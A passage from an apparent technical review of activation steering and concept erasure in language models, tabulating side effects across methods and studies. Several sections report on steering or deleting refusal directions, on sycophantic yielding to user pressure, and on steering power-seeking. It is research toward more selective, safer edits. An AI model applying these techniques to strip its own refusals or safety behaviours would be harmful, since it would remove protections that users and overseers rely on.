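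With conditional steering, all three models failed every mathematics problem but still answered most XSTest questions. Sheng and colleagues think the detector misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests. Their version may have been less well tuned than the original, but the failure shows that a narrow check can mislead, since an editor who tested only everyday questions would have concluded that the detector worked.

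AlphaSteer has also done worse in a rival paper's tests. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) gives each token its own steering strength instead of switching the edit on or off. It reports a better balance between steering and MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer on three models. AlphaSteer lost the most on Qwen2.5 7B, the model in the table. Sheng and colleagues did not use MMLU in their main tests, so the two papers' results do not directly contradict each other.

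### Suppressing some words without promoting others

Subtracting a concept's direction can make unrelated words more likely. At the last layer, a model scores each word by the dot product of the activation with that word's vector w. Subtracting s times a concept direction e changes the score by −s(w·e). This makes words whose vectors point along e less likely, as intended, but it also makes words whose vectors point the other way more likely.

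Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give an example from Steerling-8B, a model they trained with a built-in direction for each of thousands of concepts. Subtracting the direction for academic and commercial publishing promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". Their remedy is a gate that lowers a word's score only if w·e is positive:

new score = old score − s × max(0, w·e)

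For instance, suppose w·e is 2 for "journal" and −1 for "breakpoints", and s is 1. Plain subtraction lowers the score of "journal" by 2 and raises that of "breakpoints" by 1, which multiplies the probability of "breakpoints" by about 2.7 relative to a word whose score does not change. The gated edit changes only the score of "journal".

The gate does not protect words that the unwanted concept shares with a wanted one. If "paper" points along the publishing direction, it becomes less likely in a text about origami too. Madsen and colleagues combine the gate with an ordinary, ungated subtraction in earlier layers, which can still promote the opposed words. The gate also relies on a direction's effect on the word scores being easy to calculate, which is true after the last layer but not in the middle of an ordinary model.

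### Keeping length and attention intact

Aparin and Gaintseva found that changing an activation's length can harm fluency. Angular steering preserves the length by rotating the part of the activation that lies in a chosen plane and leaving the rest alone, but the rotation can still change other concepts. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the unwanted concept lies along the first coordinate. Orthogonal deletion gives (0, 4), whereas rotating until the first coordinate is zero gives (0, 5), which strengthens whatever lies along the second coordinate by a quarter.

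*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares angular steering with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B. It tests abilities at the strength that steered best, so the losses are larger than someone editing activations cautiously would accept. In the table, "queries" are vectors the model uses to find the tokens relevant to each token.

| Edit | Power-seeking (1–4) | TruthfulQA | ARC (science) | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
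|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 46.1 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Mean difference, residual stream | 2.49 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Conditional steering | 2.04 | 58.2 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 41.8 |
| Angular steering | 2.13 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 60.5 |
| Mean difference, queries | 2.55 | 66.1 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Queries, key-orthogonal | 2.51 | 65.9 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

Angular steering did less harm than ordinary additive steering but also had less effect. Its weaker effect does not fully explain the reduced harm, because conditional steering had about the same effect as angular steering on both targets but reduced GSM8K accuracy twice as much. In tests by Xenos and colleagues, however, angular steering barely changed the emotions a model expressed, raising the score on Gemma 2 9B from 23.2 to 27.2.

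The key-orthogonal version in the last row was Luo and colleagues' own method, from May 2026. It rests on an explanation of why steering harms reasoning. An attention head decides how much attention to pay to a token by taking the dot product of a query with that token's key, another vector. Adding a steering vector r to the query changes the scores of two tokens relative to each other by an amount proportional to

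r · (key of the first − key of the second)

If this difference is negative for an important token and an unimportant one, attention shifts to the unimportant one. Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens usually received 80 per cent of the attention in texts of about 250 tokens, and that steering often shifted attention away from them. On one mathematics problem, the steered model output a claim that the prompt did not give the price of a pizza, although it did.

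Query steering works by changing attention, so preventing all changes in attention would also prevent steering. When Luo and colleagues removed the directions responsible for just 20 per cent of the variation in the keys, the steering effect mostly disappeared. They therefore remove only the directions that best separate the keys of important tokens from those of unimportant ones, and only in the one-fifth of attention heads at greatest risk. Steering can still shift attention from one important token to another.

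This selective filter kept nearly all of the steering effect and most of the model's ability. GSM8K accuracy fell by 8.6 points with the filter, compared with 52.7 without it. With 16,000 tokens of context, the model found a hidden fact 97.8 per cent of the time when unedited, 72.6 per cent with plain query steering and 88.2 per cent with the filter. These figures come from steering towards a behaviour, as in most of the work on cleaner directions. The method also applies only to query edits, because changing the residual stream also alters keys, values and MLP outputs.

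### Staying where natural activations lie

Editors rarely have a complete list of the concepts to protect, and Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to do without one. They assume that real text produces activations in a thin, curved region of activation space, called a manifold, and that an edit does less damage if it moves an activation along this region instead of out of it.

MANCE erases a concept in many small steps:

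- It trains a non-linear probe for the concept and finds the direction in which the probe's answer changes fastest.
- It looks up the natural activations nearest to the one it is editing and finds the main directions in which these neighbours vary.
- It discards the part of the probe's direction that lies outside the neighbours' directions, and gives more weight to those in which the neighbours vary most.
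- It moves the activation by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours, then repeats the process, retraining the probe every eight rounds.

Avitan and colleagues tried to erase sycophancy, gender and safety from the activations of 13 language models, making 39 cases in all. Each target had a related concept to preserve, such as profession when they erased gender. They compared how much of the target each method left when accuracy on the related concept had fallen by no more than a fixed amount. They measured what was left as "leakage", which is how much more accurately a newly trained non-linear probe predicts the target than always guessing the most common label.

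| Edit | Leakage, loss of at most 1 point | Cases within limit | Leakage, loss of at most 3 points | Cases within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| LEACE and covariance matching | 9.6 | 30 | 8.9 | 38 |
| Both, then unrestricted steps | 5.7 | 20 | 9.8 | 30 |
| Both, then MANCE | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 37 |

LEACE's leakage is expected, since it protects only against linear classifiers. Covariance matching removes the main differences in how the two classes spread around their averages. The comparison between the last two rows matters most, because both use a non-linear probe. MANCE removed more of the target and stayed within the limit in more cases.

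The unrestricted version ignores the neighbours' directions, but it also has no cap on step size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting direction. Avitan and colleagues set its multiplier to 29.31, the average in MANCE. This number multiplies the activation's component along the edit direction. In MANCE, the multiplier can be that large only when the component is small enough to keep the step under the cap. Without the cap, the same multiplier can move an activation much further. Some of the damage may therefore come from larger steps. Testing a version with the cap but no restriction on direction would show how much.

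MANCE is also harder to use in a running model because it needs a neighbour search and a matrix decomposition for every activation in every round. Erasing gender took about eight minutes on a fast graphics processor, while LEACE took seconds. Avitan and colleagues measured both erasure and preservation with probes, so their results don't show how a model would behave if it continued from the edited activations.

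### Protection covers what the editor sampled

The methods need different information beyond examples of the target itself, and the information determines what they can protect.

| Method | What the editor must supply | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance | Examples of other concepts; 5 to 10 concepts give most of the benefit | The steering vector, from variation those concepts share |
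| Combined conceptors | Examples of the concept to keep | Directions that the unwanted concept does not use |
| Conditional steering | Examples of inputs to leave alone | Inputs that the detector recognises |
| AlphaSteer | Thousands of ordinary prompts | Directions in which those prompts vary |
| Gated suppression | A direction with a known effect on word scores | Words that do not point along it |
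| Angular steering | A plane in which to rotate | The activation's length and everything outside the plane |
| Key-orthogonal projection | Ordinary tasks; 250 examples already help | Attention to important tokens |
| MANCE | A large collection of natural activations | Whatever depends on staying near them |

Methods that learn from samples can protect only what shows up in the samples. With AlphaSteer, the harmless prompt at (1, 1) in the earlier example was at risk because no sampled prompt varied along the second coordinate.

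The sample does not need to contain every subject, provided that other subjects use the same directions. Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics from their roughly 15,000 ordinary prompts and recomputed the edit. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95 to 91 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B and by no more than one point on the other two models. It fell no further because the directions covered by the remaining prompts still contained 92 per cent of the energy (squared length) of the mathematics activations, compared with 97 per cent before.

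Rare kinds of request may be missing from a sample of prompts, and they get less protection even when they are present. A kind that makes up one in 10,000 requests has about a 22 per cent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 15,000. If it appears once or twice, it adds very little variation in its own directions, and AlphaSteer treats the directions with the least variation as free to use for steering. MANCE has a similar weakness where natural activations are sparse, because distant neighbours give a poor estimate of the region's shape.

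Luo and colleagues found that examples from a single domain protected attention about as well as a mixture of domains did, probably because very different tasks depend on attending to the same kinds of tokens in the prompt. But if a concept appears only in certain texts, other texts can't protect it, so anyone who wants to preserve it has to include those texts in the sample.

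## What else changes when one behaviour is steered?

Deciding what to protect requires knowing which behaviours an edit is likely to disturb. Most studies check only a few behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026) measured 67 at once and found that steering one changed, on average, between a third and a half of the others. Like most of the evidence on side effects, this result comes from additive steering. Fewer studies intervene on whole subspaces, and their results range from almost no selectivity to a good deal of it.

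### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

The 67 behaviours include giving examples, asking clarifying questions, showing empathy and refusing risky requests. For each one, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then added multiples of this direction to the residual stream at one middle layer of three open models. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the directions reliably changed the intended behaviour, and they used only those as edits. They measured the effects on all 67 behaviours.

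For each direction, they first found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. The range included negative and positive strengths, so the experiment covers suppression by subtraction as well as amplification. They then generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths, for a total of about 128,000 replies per model. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every reply on every behaviour, nearly always from 1 to 4.

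The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill each cell, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores at different steering strengths and multiplied its slope by the width of the strength range. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the effect of "minimal answers" on "giving examples" is −0.92, meaning that going from the lowest strength to the highest lowered the score for examples by almost a full point.

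| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size of a significant effect | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The control was small, but the gap between random directions and behaviour directions is so wide that generic disturbance is unlikely to explain the side effects. The number of side effects varied with the behaviour steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

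Some of these couplings are hardly a problem. Steering towards analogies also made explanations simpler for novices, which is largely what analogies are for. But shared meaning explains little of the overall pattern, because the similarity of two behaviours' written definitions barely predicted whether the behaviours were coupled.

The scores are less certain. A second model's scores closely matched the first's, but one researcher rated 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, and these ratings met the agreement standard on only four. The directions were also simple differences of means, computed from few examples, so a cleaner direction, such as the filtered ones of Xenos and colleagues, might have fewer side effects.

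### Most edits change how much the model elaborates

A single pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in each matrix. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end, and punchy writing and minimal answers are at the other. An edit that pushes a model towards one end tends to raise all the behaviours there and lower those at the other.

If this were the only pattern, every cell would be a product of two numbers:

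effect of i on j = aᵢ × bⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much steering behaviour i makes the model elaborate, and bⱼ is how strongly behaviour j depends on elaboration. Ong and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.93 between aᵢ and how much an edit lengthened the replies in all three models.

The judge might have given longer replies higher scores for examples and initiative. To test this, Ong and colleagues adjusted every score for the length of the reply and rebuilt the matrix, but the pattern remained just as dominant. The strongest pattern in the scores of unedited replies was much weaker, explaining only 9 to 10 per cent of the variance. Behaviours that vary fairly separately in ordinary replies therefore move together when someone steers the model.

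Correcting for elaboration, the main pattern, would still leave many side effects. About half of the significant ones came mostly from other patterns, and over 80 per cent of all significant effects kept their sign after the main pattern was removed. Elaboration accounted for about 60 per cent of the squared effects on four core safety behaviours in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with just over 40 per cent in the Gemma models.

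### Why similar directions are a poor warning

The cosine between two directions cannot, in general, predict the side effects of steering. The cosine of A with B equals the cosine of B with A, but steering A often affects B differently from how steering B affects A. A common safety check still relies on this measure. It computes the cosine between a steering direction and the direction of a behaviour to protect, such as refusal, and takes a value near zero to mean that the edit should leave that behaviour alone.

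Ong and colleagues looked at pairs of behaviours where steering either one significantly affected the other. In 18 to 26 per cent of these pairs, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot predict both signs correctly for such pairs.

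Such a pair can arise even in a linear model, because the direction used to induce a behaviour may differ from the direction that later layers respond to. Suppose that behaviour A rises with the dot product of the activation and (1, −1), and behaviour B with its dot product with (0.5, 1). The steering directions are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6.

| Direction added | Effect on A | Effect on B |
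|---|---|---|
| a = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| b = (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 1.1 |

Both directions raise their own behaviour. Adding a also raises B, whereas adding b lowers A.

Plain cosine similarity explained 6, 1 and 19 per cent of the variation in side effects on the three models. Ong and colleagues also tried five variants, and the highest figure was 23 per cent, on one model. The best variant differed between models, so someone editing a model would need to measure the side effects before knowing which similarity measure to trust. Edits with a higher cosine similarity to the refusal direction did not tend to increase refusal more on any of the models.

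Raj found the cosine slightly more useful. Across 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour affected another, the signed cosine had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the signed effect, but ignoring the signs reduced the correlation to 0.04. The cosine therefore weakly predicted which way a behaviour would move and barely predicted how far.

### Forecasting side effects from unedited text

Ong and colleagues replaced the cosine with a forecast that treats the steered and measured behaviours differently. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 unedited replies per model, with their scores and activations. The method has three steps:

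- Train a linear probe rⱼ for each behaviour j, which predicts the behaviour's score from activations four or five layers after the edit.
- Fit a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the edited layer.
- Send the steering direction vᵢ through W and measure how far the result extends along the probe, which gives the forecast (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ.

Swapping the two behaviours gives (Wvⱼ)·rᵢ, which can have a different size and sign. The forecast also works for behaviours that nobody can steer, because it requires only a probe for each one.

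The table shows how well several methods ranked the side effects of an unseen direction, from strongest increase to strongest decrease. A perfect ranking scores 1. The test left out behaviours the probes could not detect reliably.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe alone, without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
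| Probe on actual steered activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Repeating the measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast did clearly better than the cosine but much worse than a real measurement. In the fourth row, the probes read activations from a model that had actually been steered, yet they ranked the effects only slightly better, so most of the error comes from the probes rather than from W. This fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that a good probe can be a poor guide to what a direction does.

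For the 10 per cent of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. The cosine got 66 to 75 per cent right on its own largest predictions, and on matched cases the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The forecast's advantage is therefore better established for ranking side effects than for predicting their signs.

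The forecast also missed most of the largest measured effects, as the tenth it flagged contained only about a fifth of them. How much a behaviour changes depends mainly on the behaviour itself, because some respond to almost any edit. Averaging how much each behaviour had moved under other edits identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but this requires the measurements that the forecast is meant to avoid.

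### Making two directions perpendicular

Orthogonalising overlapping directions can reduce a side effect without eliminating it. In the example above, removing vector a's component along b leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to b. Adding this vector still raises A, by 1.12, but now lowers B by 0.16, a smaller side effect in the opposite direction. To eliminate it, the editor would have to make vector a perpendicular to (0.5, 1), the direction to which B responds, and a difference of means does not reveal that direction.

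*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested this remedy by subtracting the untargeted behaviour's direction out of the steering direction at every layer. Steering with the edited direction still induced the targeted behaviour. The untargeted behaviour also kept appearing, at rates of up to 80 per cent, so overlap between the two directions cannot have been the whole cause.

Personality traits are a popular test because psychologists treat the five main ones, such as extraversion and agreeableness, as distinct. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, computed a direction for each trait in a Llama and a Mistral model. They compared the original directions with versions made partly or fully perpendicular. They concluded that the traits occupy "a slightly coupled subspace", which limits independent control. Ong and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that making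 directions perpendicular does not eliminate interference.

Coupled traits can still be controllable if the side effect is small enough. *PERSONA* (2026) tested the directions for "nervous" and "careless", which had a correlation of 0.60. Adding only the "nervous" direction changed nervousness more than carelessness at every strength tested. This supports the claim that steering is targeted, but carelessness still changed, which is a problem for an editor who needs it to stay the same.

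### Effects that add up can still be mixed

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer an alternative to steering with crude directions. These networks represent an activation as a few active features from a large learned list, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features can be steered separately.

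The researchers generated sentences from a grammar, with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They trained several kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The features the autoencoders learned looked well separated when judged only by what they responded to. Most were sensitive to a single concept, though each concept was usually spread over about ten features.

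Mueller and colleagues then took the feature most correlated with each concept and set it to five times its highest normal value. This amounts to adding a multiple of that feature's direction to the activation. They used a probe at the last layer to measure how the edit changed the evidence for every concept.

Their test of independence checks whether a concept responds only to its own feature. The score is the effect of that feature on the concept, divided by the sum of the effects that other concepts' features have on it. A companion score, selectivity, divides the same effect by the sum of that feature's effects on other concepts. Disjointness, a different property, means that steering two features together produces the sum of their separate effects.

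Features can be perfectly disjoint without being independent, as in this made-up example:

| Feature steered | Sentiment | Domain | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Domain | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Both | +3 | +3 | +2 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the first two, so the features do not interact, but each one changes all three concepts. If the tense feature followed the same pattern, every concept would have an independence score of 2/(1 + 1) = 1. Any linear system satisfies disjointness, however badly its features mix concepts.

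The real features behaved similarly. The sum of the separate effects explained 98 to 100 per cent of the variation in the combined effects. But average independence ranged from 0.23 to 0.76, and average selectivity from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder. The other concepts together therefore changed more than the target did.

These scores look worse than they are, because the denominator adds up many effects. Mueller and colleagues counted each value of a concept, such as news or science, separately. With eight other values, a selectivity of 0.5 would mean that each changed, on average, a quarter as much as the target. Some concepts also scored far above average, up to 1.67 for independence and 1.29 for selectivity. Even so, the study used simple sentences, and nothing in how the features responded to text had suggested that steering them would affect so many other concepts.

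### How far an edit can go before ability suffers

Side effects grow with the strength of an edit, so a fair comparison measures how much each method achieves for a given amount of damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined losses in language quality, ability, safety and reliability into one score and plotted it against success on the target. Losses and success generally rose together. On both models tested, no activation steering method achieved more than an instruction in the prompt without also causing more side effects.

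Raj used this trade-off to create a rule, called a behaviour-capability frontier, for choosing the strength. The person editing the model first sets a limit on lost ability, such as three percentage points, then chooses the strength that changes the behaviour most while staying within that limit on each of three ability tests. To allow for chance, they compare the limit with the bottom of the 95 per cent confidence interval, not the measured loss. If no strength qualifies, the model stays unedited.

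Raj applied the rule to seven behaviours in four models, steering each behaviour up and down, for 56 cases in all. Raj then used new questions to check whether the chosen edits still changed the behaviour and stayed within the budget.

| Permitted loss | Cases with an edit | Passed both checks | Share of edits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
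| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Under the strictest limit on losses, 23 of the 24 edits still changed the behaviour, but only nine stayed within the limit. Some of those failures are probably noise, since a one-point loss is barely detectable with 1,500 questions. Most edits passed when the limit was three points, but they could still damage abilities that Raj had not tested, as the losses in mathematics and fluency showed.

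The frontier was also based on multiple-choice answers, and the effects of steering on those answers did not always carry over to open-ended replies. Raj had another model score open-ended replies from 0 to 4 for the steered behaviour. Subtracting the refusal direction lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it did not raise the score. Subtracting the hallucination direction was meant to suppress hallucination and was chosen because it worked on multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended replies it raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Adding the direction raised the score to about the same level.

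### What happens when the edit deletes a subspace

Adding or subtracting a direction does not remove the model's own variation along it. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested suppression more directly by deleting two-dimensional subspaces. They asked whether a model could lose one of five kinds of refusal and keep the others. The refusals were of requests that were harmful, breached copyright, asked for sexual content, involved deception or broke a platform's policies.

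For each kind, they gave the model the same requests under two instructions, one to comply and one to follow safety policies strictly. They took the differences between the two sets of activations, subtracted the average difference, and kept the two directions in which the remainder varied most. After deleting these directions, they measured the change in the log-odds that the model would answer "refuse" instead of "comply". A change of 4 multiplies or divides the odds by about 55.

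| Model | Change in the targeted kind | Average change in the other kinds | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The other kinds of refusal changed 91 to 96 per cent as much as the targeted one, so the deletion was hardly selective. The random control is as weak here as in the part-of-speech experiment, because almost any meaningful plane would outperform a random one.

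All five behaviours end in a choice between the same two words. If a model has one general mechanism for refusing, deleting part of it would affect every kind of refusal and produce the results seen here. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this method can't remove one kind of refusal without affecting the others, but weaker evidence about behaviours with different outputs.

The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma 2 9B, deleting the subspace for deception strongly affected refusals of harmful and sexual requests, but the reverse deletions had little effect. Sharma and colleagues tried to explain such differences by the overlap between subspaces. They define overlap as the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Some pairs with high overlap affected each other strongly and others did not,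 while some pairs with low overlap also had strong effects. Among larger models, the correlation between overlap and effect was about 0.35 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 in Gemma 3 27B, and a Mistral model showed a different pattern.

Large effects occurred mainly when the subspaces overlapped and the deleted one lay close to the directions most correlated with the final decision to refuse or comply. One reason for the weak link between overlap and these effects may be that Sharma and colleagues removed those decision directions before measuring overlap, but left them in the subspaces they deleted. The measured overlap therefore omits part of what the deletion removed.

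Intervening on a subspace can be much more selective. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) disrupts the 205 directions that have the least direct influence on a model's word scores. In Qwen3 8B, this reduced the model's preference for information in the prompt by up to 75 per cent on one test, while recall of memorised facts stayed almost intact. The effect was milder in Llama 3.1 8B, where the intervention made the memorised answer more likely but raised the probability of an unrelated wrong answer by almost as much. The edit seems to have weakened the prompt's influence without strengthening memory in particular.

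### Two axes that stayed largely separate

The best evidence that two directions can work independently also comes from research on reliance on the prompt. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied questions for which a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model has memorised. They computed a grounding direction by taking the average activation when the model followed the passage and subtracting the average when it followed its memory.

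Adding this direction to Qwen2.5 1.5B at a moderate strength switched the model's answer to the one in the passage on 10.2 per cent of questions and never switched it away from that answer. Scores on two general tests did not change significantly, and the model recalled about as many facts without a passage as before. But when the direction was subtracted from a version trained to follow passages, 41 per cent of replies did not commit to exactly one of the two answers, compared with 27 per cent when a random direction was subtracted.

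Excluding those unclear replies can hide an effect. In one experiment, the direction appeared to reduce reliance on the passage by 4 percentage points when only replies that chose a side were counted, but by 16.2 points when Gupta and Gupta counted every question. An edit can change which replies a measure includes, so the set of questions has to be fixed before the edit.

They then computed a second direction differently, from the contrast between prompts with and without a passage. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.146, but the earlier examples show that this is not enough to prove independence. Gupta and Gupta therefore added or subtracted one direction while continuously deleting the other. The table gives the share of questions on which the model followed the passage.

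| Model and aim | One direction deleted | Other direction also added or subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, increase | 50.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, decrease | 75.4% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, increase | 23.4% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, decrease | 78.2% | 55.6% |

The steered direction still had a significant effect in three of the four cases, so it does not have to act through the deleted direction. In the remaining case, the deletion alone had already raised the rate from 46.7 to 50.4 per cent, which may have left less room for improvement.

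This is real independence between two mechanisms, but the experiment measured only one behaviour, following the passage, so it does not test selective suppression.

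## Can two behaviours that look alike be separated?

Selective suppression is hardest when the unwanted behaviour resembles a wanted one. A model that drops a correct answer because a user objects looks much like one that corrects a mistake because a user supplies evidence. A model may also refuse a harmless request in the same words it uses to refuse a harmful one. Researchers have tried to separate both pairs and have had more success with refusals.

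### Giving way and updating

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) use short conversations to tell the first two behaviours apart. In one, a user asks what Brendan Canty does for a living, and the model correctly answers that he is a musician. When the user doubts this without giving a reason, the model changes its answer to poet. In the other, the model wrongly names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto. When the user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's first violin concerto, the model corrects its answer to Bruch.

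They measure each behaviour with its own rate:

yielding rate = correct answers that become wrong under pressure / all answers that were correct at first

updating rate = wrong answers that become correct after evidence / all answers that were wrong at first

The pressure message suggests a particular wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. The evidence appears either as a reference note or as the user's opinion. Ma and colleagues tested four models on TruthfulQA, PopQA (questions about obscure people and things), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (mathematics problems). The table shows each model's average over the four datasets, in per cent.

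| Model | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 60.7 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6 | 64.1 | 55.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 59.8 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3 resisted pressure best but also updated least.

EX-FEVER results need careful interpretation because a true-or-false question has only one other answer. A model that switched its answer after every reply would score 100 per cent on both rates, regardless of the evidence.

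Ma and colleagues first tried training, which changes the weights, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training the models only to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those it also reduced updating. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 on EX-FEVER, yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points and updating fell by between 48.9 and 53.7 points. When the training data included examples of both behaviours, yielding fell by 26.4 points for the same model and dataset, and updating rose slightly. Combined training still involved a trade-off in seven of the 16 combinations, but the EX-FEVER result shows that training can sometimes reduce yielding without reducing updating.

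### Shared components and similar directions

To find out why the behaviours interfere, Ma and colleagues looked for the attention heads and neurons (single units of an MLP) responsible for each. They gave every component a score:

score = average of (activity with feedback − activity without) × (change in m per unit of activity)

Here m is the logarithm of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's. A component scores highly if the feedback changes its activity and that change affects the choice between the two answers.

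On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also among the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35 out of 50. Across all four datasets, the two lists of 50 neurons overlapped by 38 to 90 per cent, whereas random lists would overlap by less than 0.03 per cent.

The components affect the answers. On PopQA, Ma and colleagues ran the models without feedback but set the top 5,000 components to the activity they have with feedback. This reproduced 63 to 85 per cent of the feedback's effect on m, while random components reproduced almost none. The test confirms that each list contributes to its own behaviour, but it does not show that the shared components have the same function in both.

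Some overlap is likely, because both behaviours involve reading a follow-up message and choosing between the same kinds of answer. The ranking also ignores the sign of the score, so a shared component might push towards the right answer for one behaviour and the wrong answer for the other. A stronger control would compare these lists with one for a neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer.

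The directions have the same problem. Ma and colleagues computed each one as the difference between mean activations with and without feedback. The feedback was pressure for the yielding direction and evidence for the updating direction. The cosine between the two directions, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets. But both directions include whatever changes when a user sends any second message. Suppose each direction is the sum of this common part and a part of its own, with all the parts perpendicular and the two individual parts equally long. The cosine then equals the common part's share of each direction's squared length. A common part that made up 60% of the squared length would therefore produce a cosine of 0.6, even if pressure and evidence had nothing else in common.

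### Steering after orthogonalising

Using only TruthfulQA, Ma and colleagues then tested whether orthogonalising the two directions made steering more selective. They steered each model at three sites (a whole layer, the top attention heads or the top neurons) with three aims (less yielding, more updating or both), giving nine settings per model. They counted a setting as selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved with both forms of evidence.

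| Model | Selective settings, before → after orthogonalising | Top 50 neurons shared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 → 1 | 35 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 → 3 | 39 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 → 5 | 45 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 → 1 | 32 | 0.66 |

Orthogonalising raised the number of selective settings from five to ten out of 36, which Ma and colleagues call a modest gain that depends on the model. Even that description may overstate the gain, because the test had only 120 questions and, in six of the ten settings, each updating score improved by a single question. Yielding fell in only seven of the ten, compared with all five before orthogonalising. The best result for Llama 3.1 came from steering attention heads after orthogonalising. The model then kept five more of its 53 correct answers under pressure, and corrected three more of its 67 wrong answers when shown a note and one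 more when the user made the same claim. Gemma's best result came without orthogonalising.

In the table, Gemma had the most shared neurons and the most selective settings. If shared components were the main obstacle, models with more overlap should be harder to steer selectively. These results do not support that explanation, although four models are too few to establish a pattern.

The way Ma and colleagues orthogonalised the directions may also have limited the benefit. They removed from each direction its component along the other's original direction. For example, a yielding direction of (1, 0) and an updating direction of (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. They become (0.64, −0.48) and (0, 0.8), which have a cosine of −0.6 and so are still not perpendicular. Subtracting the new yielding direction and adding the new updating direction gives (−0.64, 1.28), which points the same way as the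 same edit made with the original directions. When the two original directions have equal length, orthogonalising therefore changes the strength of this combined edit but not its direction. In the experiment, the number of selective settings with both goals stayed at one, and the whole gain came from settings with a single goal.

### Is giving way just too much updating?

Yielding to a user may be a form of updating on evidence rather than a separate behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model yields because it treats a user's unsupported claim as stronger evidence than it is.

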